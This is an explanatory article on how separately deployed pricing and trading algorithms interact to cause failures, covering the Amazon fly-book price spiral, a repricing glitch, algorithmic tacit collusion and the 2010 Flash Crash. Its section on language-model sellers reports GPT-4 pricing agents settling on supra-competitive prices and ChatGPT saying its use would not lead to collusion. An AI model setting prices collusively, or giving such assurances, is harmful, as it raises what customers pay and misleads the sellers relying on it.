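# System-wide failures from separately deployed narrow algorithms

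## What it means for separately built algorithms to share a market

Computer programs set many of the prices in online shops and send a large share of the orders on stock exchanges. Each program usually has one job, and its owner tests it for that job. The programs still affect one another, because some react to prices that others set or move. Occasionally, their combined reactions produce a price or a loss that none of the owners intended. Safety engineers and computer scientists have studied the same kind of problem in spacecraft, ferries and computer networks, and they supplied much of the vocabulary used to describe it.

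Two programs are enough to produce this kind of failure. Suppose a fund wants to sell 800 shares in a company. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so the fund's program sells 200 at a time, a minute apart, at the best price available. Most of the nearby offers to buy come from a dealer, a firm that makes money by buying shares for slightly less than it sells them. If somebody sells the dealer all the shares it was ready to take at its best price, the dealer's program cancels its other offers to buy for five minutes, since a heavy seller may know some bad news. Both rules are sensible, but the fund's program keeps selling after the dealer's offers are gone. The fund sells half its shares about 3 percent below the starting price, and the dealer holds shares worth less than it paid for them minutes earlier. This happens even though there was no bad news and both programs worked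 as instructed.

Each of these programs is a *narrow algorithm*, an automated system limited to one task and a small set of actions, such as setting a price or executing an order. Narrowness is appealing as a safety measure because a system limited in its task and actions seems limited in the harm it can do. The fund's program, for example, can only sell 800 shares of one company, so the worst it can do would seem to be to sell them badly.

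The *shared environment* puts that claim in question. This is the market, network or other resource through which separately owned systems affect one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes direct interaction, where components observe each other or exchange information, from indirect interaction, where each reacts to changes in its surroundings. The fund and the dealer interact only indirectly. Neither program refers to the other, and neither owner could have found the problem by rereading its own code.

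### How a sale moves a price

For each share, an exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Just before the fund's first sale, the book might look like this.

| Side | Price | Shares | Whose offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $100.20 | 300 | other traders |
| Sell | $100.10 | 200 | dealer |
| Buy | $99.90 | 200 | dealer |
| Buy | $99.80 | 300 | dealer |
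| Buy | $99.70 | 500 | dealer |
| Buy | $99.00 | 200 | other traders |
| Buy | $97.00 | 600 | other traders |

Every line is a *limit order*, an instruction to buy or sell at a stated price or better, which waits until someone accepts it. A *market order* specifies a quantity but no price, and the exchange matches it immediately with the best waiting offers. A market order to sell 100 shares takes half of the top buy offer and leaves the best price at $99.90. A market order to sell 800 shares uses up the buy offers at $99.90 and $99.80 and takes 300 of the 500 shares at $99.70. The seller receives an average of about $99.79 a share, and the best remaining buy offer is 20 cents lower than before.

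*Liquidity* is how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far. In this book, a seller can sell a thousand shares within 20 cents of the best price, and the dealer supplies all of that liquidity.

When the two programs run, the fund's first 200 shares sell at $99.90. That exhausts the dealer's best offer to buy, so the dealer's program cancels its other two. A minute later the best offer is $99.00, and the next 200 shares sell at that price. The last two lots sell at $97.00. The fund has received a little over $98.20 a share, about $1,250 less in total than if the dealer's offers had stayed in place. The dealer owns 200 shares that it bought at $99.90, and the latest trade was at $97.00. The fund could have used limit orders with a floor of $99.50, but it would then have had 600 shares unsold at the end of the five minutes.

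A dealer that keeps offers to both buy and sell shares on the book is a *market maker*. The gap between its two prices, 20 cents here, compensates it for the risk of holding shares whose price may fall. The fund's program is a crude *execution algorithm*, which splits a large order into small ones and sends them to the market over time.

Many market makers are also *high-frequency traders*: firms whose programs trade very often, hold positions briefly and keep them small. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) says the term has no precise legal or regulatory definition. A finance course's page, also called *High-Frequency Trading*, lists five traits that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, associated with such firms in 2010: very fast and sophisticated programs, computers placed at the exchange, positions opened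 and closed within a very short time, many orders cancelled soon after the firm sends them, and holdings close to zero at the end of the day. The small holdings matter most here, because a firm that buys readily but means to resell soon will hold only a limited number of shares, and a large seller can reach that limit.

Two more instruments carry price movements from one order book to another. A *stock-index future* is a contract that settles on a fixed later date and whose value follows an index of many shares. Investors can use it to quickly bet on, or insure against, a move in the whole market. An *exchange-traded fund* holds a basket of shares and itself trades on an exchange like a single share. When the future falls and a fund tracking the same index does not, traders can profit by buying the future and selling the fund, and their programs scan for such gaps all day. These trades pull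 the two prices back together, but they also spread selling from futures to shares within moments. This link matters for the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered in about half an hour.

The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) finds that algorithmic trading improves liquidity and market quality in normal conditions, more clearly for shares than for bonds, but that some types may make periods of stress worse. The dealer in the example fits both findings, because its program offers a thousand shares' worth of liquidity within 20 cents only until someone sells heavily.

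### Three kinds of failure

If both programs worked, it is odd to call the fund's sale a failure, so engineers have had to define the word. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) defines it by requirements, so that a component fails when it does not perform its intended function. A car's brakes have not failed if the driver applies them too late to stop. By this definition, an accident can happen without any component failing. As NASA's Mars Polar Lander descended, the opening of its landing legs produced spurious signals, which engineers had expected and did not consider a defect. The onboard software interpreted the signals as touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines too early, so the lander crashed. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. Making the legs or the software more reliable would not have prevented it.

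An *interaction failure* is a harmful outcome that occurs even though every component does what its owner specified, as when two programs raised the price of a book on Amazon into the millions of dollars in 2011. A *component failure* is a harmful outcome that starts when one system departs from its owner's specification, as when an order router at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out a large number of unintended orders in 2012.

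A *common-cause failure* occurs when many systems fail or act together because they share a design, a signal or a supplier. For example, twenty funds that license the same risk model might all sell the same shares on the same morning. The term comes from reliability engineering, where it is narrower. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it as the failure of two or more structures, systems or components from a single shared cause, such as a common manufacturer or common maintenance. The funds' programs have not failed in that sense, but for markets the term has to cover joint action too, because working programs that all sell at once can do as much damage as broken ones.

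Common-cause and interaction failures can look alike from outside, because both end with many systems selling at once. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would have happened if the systems could not react to one another's trades. In a common-cause failure, twenty funds with the same model would still have sold, whereas in an interaction failure each fund sold only because an earlier sale had lowered the price. An event can easily involve both, with a shared model starting the selling and the falling price keeping it going.

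The boundary with component failure is less clear than the definitions suggest, because it depends heavily on what the owner specified. A critic could argue that the dealer wrote a bad specification, so the fault lies in one component. But a better rule would have to allow for the fund's program, which the dealer cannot see, and for every other program that might enter the market, whereas the lander's designers had both parts in their own design.

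The capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge, which killed 193 people, is closer to a market as Leveson describes it. Separate people decided on the ship's design, the harbour's design, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable, without knowing how their choices affected one another's. Leveson considers all of them to have decided reliably given the information they had. That seems generous as a description of the whole accident, because the crewman who should have closed the bow doors was asleep in his cabin. The ferry sank because a component failed, and a set of uncoordinated decisions had made that failure deadly.

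### Emergent misbehaviour

Computer scientists described the pattern some years before the Flash Crash. *Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2005) discusses networks of independent programs with no central control, where locally reasonable decisions add up to a collective malfunction. In the case it examines, programs acting on outdated reports of which resources were free caused wasteful swings in use.

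A year later, Mogul's *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* gave the subject its name. He started from the familiar idea of emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of a complex system that is hard to predict from the behaviour of its components. He called the unwanted sort "emergent misbehavior" and expected more of it as software became more complex, interconnected and widespread. He wanted researchers to study its causes and build tools to anticipate, detect, diagnose and reduce it. His examples ranged from internet routing to London's Millennium Footbridge, where the sway of the bridge and the steps of the walkers reinforced each other. Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior* notes that most of Mogul's examples come from operating systems and networks and involve lost speed or unfair sharing, seldom outright breakdown. The examples show that emergent misbehavior happens but give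 little indication of how often it happens or how bad it can get.

No author sees both the fund's program and the dealer's program, so it is unclear who should fix a failure in how they interact. Some readers have doubted that such failures are anything new. In *11/3 Reviews*, a collection of student comments from a course at Brown University, Gomez (2009) accepted the idea for ants and drivers, who act independently and do not see the whole. But he argued that software has an author who generally does see the whole, so an unforeseen result is just a bug. Another student, James Tavares, likewise saw many of the examples as bad design that someone should fix. This objection is fair for a program with one architect, but it has much less force in a market, where programmers work independently, like Gomez's drivers.

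Rushby is sceptical of the word "emergent". People call a traffic jam emergent only until they have a model that explains it, so the word may mean only that they can't explain it yet. He still thinks the failures are real, and traces them to ignorance about what each component can do, how the components interact, and what the owners will turn out to care about in the combined system. The last is easy to overlook. Avoiding collisions is a safety goal for a self-driving car, but "collision" has no meaning for the brakes or the steering taken separately. Similarly, the task of selling 200 shares a minute includes no reference to an orderly price, so a test of that task will not check for one.

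In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) study computer systems that stay in a bad state after the shock that caused it has passed. They attribute this to components that would each settle down if left alone, but that disturb one another as they adjust. In their running example, a server can answer 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A second program forwards users' requests to the server and resends any that go unanswered for four steps.

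Suppose the server can answer 35 requests a step and a brief surge leaves more than 140 in the queue. Each new request now waits more than four steps, so the second program sends it again before the first answer arrives. The server then receives about 60 requests a step, more than it can answer, so the waits grow and the program sends more copies. The backlog keeps growing even after the surge ends, while the server spends much of its capacity on requests it has already answered. In the model runs by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, a milder surge caused only a temporary disturbance.

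The dealer's program is somewhat similar: cancelling its offers protects the dealer but removes the liquidity that the fund's program needs. The similarity is limited, because the trouble stops when the fund runs out of shares after four sales. The remedies differ more. An engineer can fix the server by having it answer original requests before copies, which works because one operator controls the queue.

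### Limited actions and limited harm

The example shows that a program's effects cannot be inferred from its actions alone. The fund's program sent the same orders whether the dealer stayed or withdrew, but its selling moved the price by 20 cents if the dealer stayed and by $2.90 if the dealer withdrew. Anyone who had certified the program by listing its permitted actions would have missed this difference. The example does not refute the claim that a limited system can do only limited harm, since the fund lost $1,250 on a sale of about $80,000 and the price could recover once the dealer's offers returned.

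Limits on individual programs add up, so that a hundred programs can together do at most a hundred times the damage of one, only if the damage each does is independent of what the others are doing. Adding up the limits also leaves out people who are not trading. A lower price affects everyone who holds the share, including an investor who has borrowed against it.

How far the effects spread depends on the system. The sociologist Charles Perrow blamed certain accidents on two properties: interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can readily see, and tight coupling, where a change in one part quickly alters many others. He thought accidents were inevitable in systems with both properties, and fast programs linked through shares, funds and futures have a good deal of both. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais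 and Leveson (2011) find this view too pessimistic, because designers can loosen the coupling. In their example, air traffic control, aircraft share the sky safely because the system's designers divided the airspace into sectors, restricted the handovers between them and kept wide gaps between planes.

A shared environment therefore does not refute the claim by itself, and under some formal conditions the safety of the parts does carry over to the whole. In air traffic, however, an authority sets the distances between aircraft. The fund and the dealer have only the exchange between them, and its rules allow every order and cancellation that the two programs sent, unless somebody wrote those rules with such a pair in mind.

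## Pricing programs that react to one another

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, each for more than a million dollars. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes repeatedly reloading the page until he could explain the prices.

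Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports that one seller, profnath, was asking $1,730,045.91 for the book and the other, bordeebook, was asking $2,198,177.95. The next day both prices were close to $2.8 million and less than $5,000 apart, and by the end of that day bordeebook's had risen to $3,536,675.57. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The climb ended on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. On 19 April profnath dropped its price to $106.23, and bordeebook soon followed with $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much.

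### Loop gain

If bordeebook's price is b, profnath moves to 0.9983b, and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983b, or about 1.268b. Each full round of reactions therefore raises the price by about 27 percent, whatever the starting price. The figure 1.268 is the *loop gain*, the factor by which a change grows or shrinks in one full round. After n rounds, bordeebook's price is b × 1.268ⁿ. With a more precise loop gain (1.268429), this formula fits the recorded prices very closely.

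| Rounds after the first sighting | bordeebook's price, calculated | bordeebook's price, recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (starting point) | $2,198,177.95 |
| 1 | $2,788,233 | nearly $2.8 million |
| 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

An error of about $40 after ten rounds suggests that nobody touched either rule, or typed in a price by hand, during that time.

From the reset price of $134.97, the same rules would have raised the price past its old peak in 51 rounds, or about seven weeks at one round a day. Anderson, in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book at $237.19 on 23 April, so the price was rising again. But the old multipliers would have taken bordeebook's price to about $171, $217 and then $275 in successive rounds, so somebody had probably changed a rule or a price since the reset.

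Eisen saw only the prices and had to infer the sellers' reasons. The prices establish the two multipliers and the order of the moves, and they are so regular that software was almost certainly involved. He assumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Why bordeebook charged 27 percent more than its competitor is harder to explain. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook had no copy. It had many good ratings, so it could list a book that someone else was selling, wait for a buyer who trusted it more, then buy the other seller's copy and keep the difference. He also considered that bordeebook might own a copy and hope that buyers would pay extra for a well-rated seller. Either way, both programs apparently did what their owners wanted, so this was an interaction failure, though nobody seems to have lost anything by it.

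The same arithmetic applies to any two sellers who each set their price at a fixed multiple of the other's. If their multipliers are x and y, the loop gain is x times y. Prices grow without limit if the gain is above one and shrink until they reach some floor if it is below one. Two sellers who both used profnath's rule would have a gain of 0.9966 and would halve their prices in about 204 rounds. How long anyone has to notice depends on how fast the programs run. The halving would take nearly seven months at one round a day, but less than three and a half hours at one round a minute.

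Many plausible rules also add a fixed amount, for example to cover postage. One full round then turns a price p into gp + c, where g is the loop gain and c is a constant. If g is below one, the price settles at c/(1 − g) instead of sinking to the floor. With a gain of 0.9 and a constant of $2, it settles at $20 from any starting point. With a gain above one, the constant makes little difference, and a price that starts high enough still keeps rising without limit.

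With more than two sellers, the result depends on whose price each program follows. Suppose each follows its lowest-priced rival. If a third seller also undercuts by 0.17 percent, the two undercutters keep lowering their prices in response to each other and bordeebook stays 27 percent above them, so prices fall slowly instead of exploding. If the third seller's price never changes, prices settle with profnath just below the fixed price and bordeebook about 27 percent above profnath. The used copies at $35.54 did not stop the rise, presumably because both programs compared only new copies. When every program responds to a weighted mixture of its rivals' prices, the weights form a matrix, and the size of its largest eigenvalue replaces the single loop gain. Control engineers' small-gain theorem extends the same idea to components that do more than multiply.

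Unlike a change in the gain, a price cap would have ended the spiral with both multipliers unchanged. If profnath had capped its price at $500, bordeebook's would have stopped at $635.29. A $500 cap on bordeebook's price would have held profnath's at $499.15. Either seller could have set a cap alone, without knowing that the other program existed. Eisen remarked that neither program had a built-in sanity check on the prices it produced.

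### One vendor and many sellers

Between 7 and 8 p.m. on 12 December 2014, many items on Amazon's British site went on sale for as little as a penny. The sellers all used RepricerExpress, a program that adjusts prices to keep them competitive. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reports that one of them, the games retailer Go2Games, had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers had paid £146.59. Amazon cancelled most of the orders but could not recall those that had already left its warehouses. One merchant quoted in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* put the loss at £100,000 of stock within two hours.

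A self-reinforcing loop is not the most likely explanation, although Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) described one, and from outside this looks like the book case in reverse, with a loop gain below one and a penny as the floor. If sellers undercut each other by 1 percent at a time, a £10 item needs nearly 700 successive cuts to reach a penny, or about one every five seconds for an hour. A working program would also have stopped at the minimum price each seller had set, but Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* says the software somehow ignored that safeguard. The vendor's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, said only that a software problem had caused it to send incorrect prices to Amazon, and two days later the company was still looking for the cause.

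So the incident was probably a component failure that became a common-cause failure because many shops had the same supplier. Their prices would have dropped even if no program could see a rival's price, whereas bordeebook's price would not have changed without that information.

Price limits would have helped in both cases, but they have to be kept where the fault cannot affect them. The sellers' minimum prices were stored in the program that failed. Amazon had already told its British sellers that from 14 January 2015 they would have to set a minimum and a maximum price for each product on Amazon's own system. If a seller set no limits, Amazon would apply default rules and remove listings whose prices looked like errors.

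### High prices that settle

The sellers of the fly book had good reason to correct a price at which nobody would buy, but they would have had less reason if both programs had settled at a price that customers disliked but paid. In *tacit collusion*, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it seldom applies to such sellers. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), people began asking whether software could do this by itself in about 2015, and the question became a major topic after one set of simulations.

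Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated pairs of learning programs setting prices in an artificial market (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020). Each program sold one of two similar products at a cost of 1 per unit and chose among 15 prices. The competitive price is about 1.47, meaning that if both sellers charge it, neither can earn more in a single period by changing its own price. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.93. The programs had no information about demand for their products and no instructions to cooperate.

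The programs used *Q-learning*, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it could charge. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 225 rows, 15 columns and 3,375 cells. Each cell held an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the program updated the cell it had just used:

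new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value in the next situation's row)

The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, is the weight on new experience. The discount factor δ, 0.95, is the weight on the next period's profit relative to this period's. At first the programs chose prices at random. Over time they experimented less, and more often chose the price with the highest value in the current row. A session ended when neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods, which usually took several hundred thousand periods or more.

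Calvano and colleagues measured profit gain on a scale from 0 percent, the competitive profit, to 100 percent, the monopoly profit. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, and the average gain was between 70 and 90 percent. In the combination they studied most closely, the gain was 85 percent with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

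### How a punishment works

When two rivals both charge a high price, either could take customers from the other by charging a little less. The standard economic explanation for why neither does is that a price cut would start a price war that costs more than the cut brings in. Calvano and colleagues tested for this by interfering with programs that had finished learning. In a typical case, both programs had settled at a price of 1.78 before the test.

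1. The experimenters override one program for a single period and lower its price. It wins customers and earns more in that period.
2. In the next period the other program lowers its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, almost regardless of how big the original cut was. The program that made the cut is now following its own table again, and it also charges a low price.
3. Both prices climb back over the next few periods, and in most cases they have returned to 1.78 after five to seven.
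4. Over the whole episode, the seller that cut its price has lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit, which is total future profit with later periods counting for less.

The price war punishes the price cut, and the return to high prices rewards ending the war. Price cuts of this kind were unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. The programs priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory of past prices and so could not respond to a cut. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, the profit gain dropped from over 80 percent to 16 percent. These results match what the theory of collusion predicts, so Calvano and colleagues called the behavior genuine tacit collusion.

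### The argument over incomplete learning

Critics have replied that the programs may charge high prices because they stopped learning too early. A Q-learning program updates only one cell of its value table at a time and experiments less and less, so it may never find out that a lower price would earn more. The price can then stay high without any threat of retaliation. Abada and Lambin traced the high prices to this lack of exploration. Asker and colleagues had short-sighted programs also work out, after each period, what every other price would have earned and update those cells too. Prices fell to the competitive level.

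Den Boer and colleagues criticized the test, showing that pairs of strategies can produce the same sequence of a cut, a response and a return without being in equilibrium or containing any punishment scheme. They argued that a proper test would have to check every possible departure from the settled price, which they managed only for programs with two prices to choose from. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel also doubted that a firm would adopt software that takes so long to train and that competitors can exploit.

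Calvano and colleagues had answers to much of this. In about half of the sessions in their main experiment, neither program could have done better against the other at the prices they had reached, and the average loss from imperfect choices was 0.2 percent. Profits began to rise long before learning was complete, and a firm could do much of the training in simulation before using the program in a real market. In a later paper, they distinguished genuine collusion from spurious high prices, which occur when a program fails to recognise that a price cut would be profitable. They classed their 2020 results as genuine collusion because of the price wars and the effect of the discount factor.

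In an October 2026 study, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso carried out the more complete test with all 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same artificial market, switched learning off and examined the finished tables. They reproduced the price war. A single forced cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, because it gained 0.035 at once but lost 0.208 in later periods. They then calculated the best possible plan against each finished program, which could involve several price changes in a row. On average this plan earned 17.5 percent more than leaving the price unchanged, so the supposed threat did not deter a well-planned cut.

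The same study contains other evidence against punishment. When the experimenters forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival usually responded with the same sort of price war, as Epivent and Lambin had found earlier. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the two tables led back to the same prices from all 225 possible situations, so the return after a cut was not specific to the cut. The programs also did badly against a scripted opponent that charged a high price until it was undercut and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77 percent of the programs had undercut this opponent. A Q-table can store a real punishment rule, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two by hand and both worked.

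This settles much of the argument in the critics' favour, at least for this market and this kind of program. When economists call high prices collusive, they mean that a seller would not profit from cutting them, and here a seller would. The gap may be smaller for programs that train longer. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4 percent, but they did this with only five pairs. Prices stayed high in every version. Customers pay the same whether prices stay high because of a threat or because no seller tries a better plan, but only in the second case could a seller with better software undercut them.

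The two accounts also differ on what happens when a program meets a new rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on a scale from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level. Prices averaged 0.669 between programs that had trained together, but only 0.134 between programs from different pairs. Calvano and colleagues saw a similar collapse, from 85 percent of the possible profit gain to about 20 percent, but they let the programs keep learning, and profits recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. A new competitor or a software update might therefore lower prices, though perhaps not for long if the programs keep learning.

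### High prices without threats

Prices can also end up high in two simpler ways that involve no punishment, and a small example shows both. Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 12 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's price. The competitive price is $4, at which each shop sells 8 units and earns $32. If they acted as one firm, they would charge $6 and earn $36 each.

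The first route needs only a difference in speed. If one shop can change its price at any time and the other only once a week, the slow shop knows that the fast one will respond to its price. When the slow shop charges p, the fast shop's best response is 3 + p/4, so it raises its price when the slow shop does. The slow shop therefore does best by charging about $4.29, and the fast shop responds with about $4.07. Both earn more than $32, and the fast shop gains more, although neither is punishing or threatening the other.

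Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, modeled this kind of competition after studying hourly prices at five large online retailers. Each firm changed prices at regular intervals, but some did so much more often than others, and the faster firms seemed to use automatic rules based on rivals' prices. In the model, simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even when firms compete normally. An earlier version of the paper adds that if every firm has fast automated rules, prices can reach the collusive level without the traditional strategies of collusion.

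The second route is a mistaken estimate of demand. Suppose each shop estimates demand from its own past prices and sales and ignores its rival. If the two shops have tended to raise and lower their prices together, each will have lost only 1 sale for every extra dollar, because its rival's increase sent some customers back. Each shop therefore underestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone. In the example, both would conclude that the best price is $6, the same price a monopolist would charge.

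Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt described this danger in 2015 for revenue management programs, and Calvano and colleagues call it "collusion by mistake". *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds high prices among programs that estimate a demand curve and then choose the best price for it. The programs don't need to learn threats, and firms don't need to update in exact step. Ordinary pricing software probably resembles these programs more than it resembles Q-learning, so this route may well be more common.

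### Evidence from petrol stations

Real markets are harder to study because firms rarely disclose what software they use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examined German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. There was no public list of the stations that bought it, so the researchers searched each station's price record for abrupt changes in signs of automated pricing. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became available.

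Simply comparing adopters with non-adopters would still have been misleading, since a station might buy the software because its local market was already changing. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at each chain's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions around one station. They found that adoption raised margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it. In a January 2021 version of the study, they reported that this happened only at stations with local competitors. In the December 2020 version, they found that in markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

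Stations without competitors did not gain from the software, as they should have if it only helped stations judge what customers would pay. This suggests that the software raised margins by affecting competition, and Clark and Ershov, two members of the team, draw the same conclusion in a 2023 summary. The researchers had price data but no access to the programs, so they could not tell whether the higher margins came from learned punishment, faster reactions, mistaken estimates of demand or some combination. They also had to infer which stations had adopted the software and when.

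### Language models as sellers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid the long training that made Q-learning look impractical. A seller can describe the task in plain English and start at once. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of pricing programs based on GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each period, each program received the prices of the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written the period before. It then wrote new notes and chose a price. The programs could communicate only through prices.

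Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, running each 21 times for 300 periods. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit. One added that it should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the other that pricing below the competitor usually means more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both, but they were much higher under the instructions that stressed profitability, where total profits came close to the monopoly level. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without thinking about competitors.

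To test whether references to price wars in the model's notes affected its prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the model set prices again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised prices by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount, so the notes do influence pricing. This result explains less about the original runs, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the notes mentioned a price war.

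The programs also responded mildly to each other. Under the profitability instructions, a competitor's price that was $1 lower in one period went with a price about 10 cents lower in the next. Each program's own previous price had a stronger influence, about 48 cents on the dollar. If both prices rose by $1 for some outside reason, about 59 cents of the increase would remain after one period and 34 cents after two. The loop gain is therefore about 0.59, which is well below one, so the prices settle. A check for runaway prices would find nothing wrong, however high the prices settled.

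Fish and colleagues got similar results when different algorithms competed against each other, and also in tests with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. They also asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set prices would lead a seller into collusion, and it answered that it would not.

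## How a selling program and fast traders produced the Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) note in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* that no news that day could explain such a brief collapse. On 30 September, staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published the official explanation, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. They blamed a large automated sale of stock-index futures when buyers were already scarce, and the reactions of other traders' programs.

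The futures were E-mini contracts on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, so one was worth about $56,000 when the sale began. E-minis trade only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and their prices usually move slightly ahead of share prices.

### The order to sell

The joint report described the seller only as a mutual fund company. Fortune's *Last weeks flash crash catalyzed by one firm* (2010) had already identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm that managed $74 billion, mostly in shares. The firm said the trades were part of its funds' normal operation. Selling futures makes money when the market falls, so it offsets losses on shares a fund wants to keep.

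The firm sold on a day when, as CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010), worsening economic news from Europe had made markets skittish since the morning. By mid-afternoon, he wrote, sellers were having trouble finding buyers.

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, an execution algorithm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A volume target is a reasonable way to sell discreetly when volume is high because there are plenty of buyers, as is usually the case in a busy market, but it stops working when volume rises for some other reason and the market can't absorb a faster sale.

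According to the joint report, the E-mini market had seen only two single-day selling programs as large in the previous 12 months. One came from the same seller, which that time combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. The seller took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of that earlier program, but completed the whole sale on 6 May in about 20 minutes.

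### From 2:32 to 3:06 p.m.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011), economists with access to the CFTC's record of every E-mini trade, reconstructed the path of the price.

| Eastern time | E-mini price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | 1,127.75 | The selling program starts |
| about 2:42 | | The steepest part of the fall begins |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | 1,070.00 at the end | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another |
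| 2:45:28 | 1,056.00 | The exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 | Trading resumes |
| 2:45:38 | | A rapid rise begins |
| 3:06:00 | 1,123.75 | The price is almost back where it started |

For the first few minutes, the program found enough buyers. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought some of the contracts, and investors who wanted to hold E-minis bought others. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought E-minis while selling shares or share funds.

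The high-frequency traders did not want to hold the contracts they bought. Shortly before the pause, they began competing with the selling program for the remaining buyers. They sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell considerably further as they did.

When outside buyers became scarce, the fast traders sold largely to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. That was more than 1,900 contracts a second, compared with an average of about 99 a second for the entire market over the previous three days. The joint report called this a "hot potato" effect because the same contracts kept changing hands among traders who didn't want to hold them for long.

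By 2:45:28, the order book contained offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The selling program had been averaging about 2,700 contracts a minute, so it alone could have used up these offers in under 25 seconds. The price had dropped from 1,070 to 1,062, and a burst of orders then took it to 1,056 within about a second.

### The five-second pause

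The next trade would have lowered the price by another 6.5 index points. The CME had a safeguard called Stop Logic, which checked whether a pending trade would fall outside a set range, 6 points in either direction for the E-mini. If so, it suspended trading for five seconds, during which traders could still send, change or cancel orders. The exchange then restarted the market as it does every morning, with an auction that matched the waiting orders at a single price.

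The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and continued selling after the pause, with the other 40,000 sold while prices were recovering. Kirilenko and colleagues identified the accounts that ended the day as large net buyers or sellers. In the 13 minutes of falling prices, these sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, while the buyers bought only about 50,000. In the 23 minutes of rising prices, the sellers sold more than 110,000 and the buyers bought about the same number. The sale was therefore harmful because there were too few buyers at the time, and the market could absorb even more selling when there were enough buyers.

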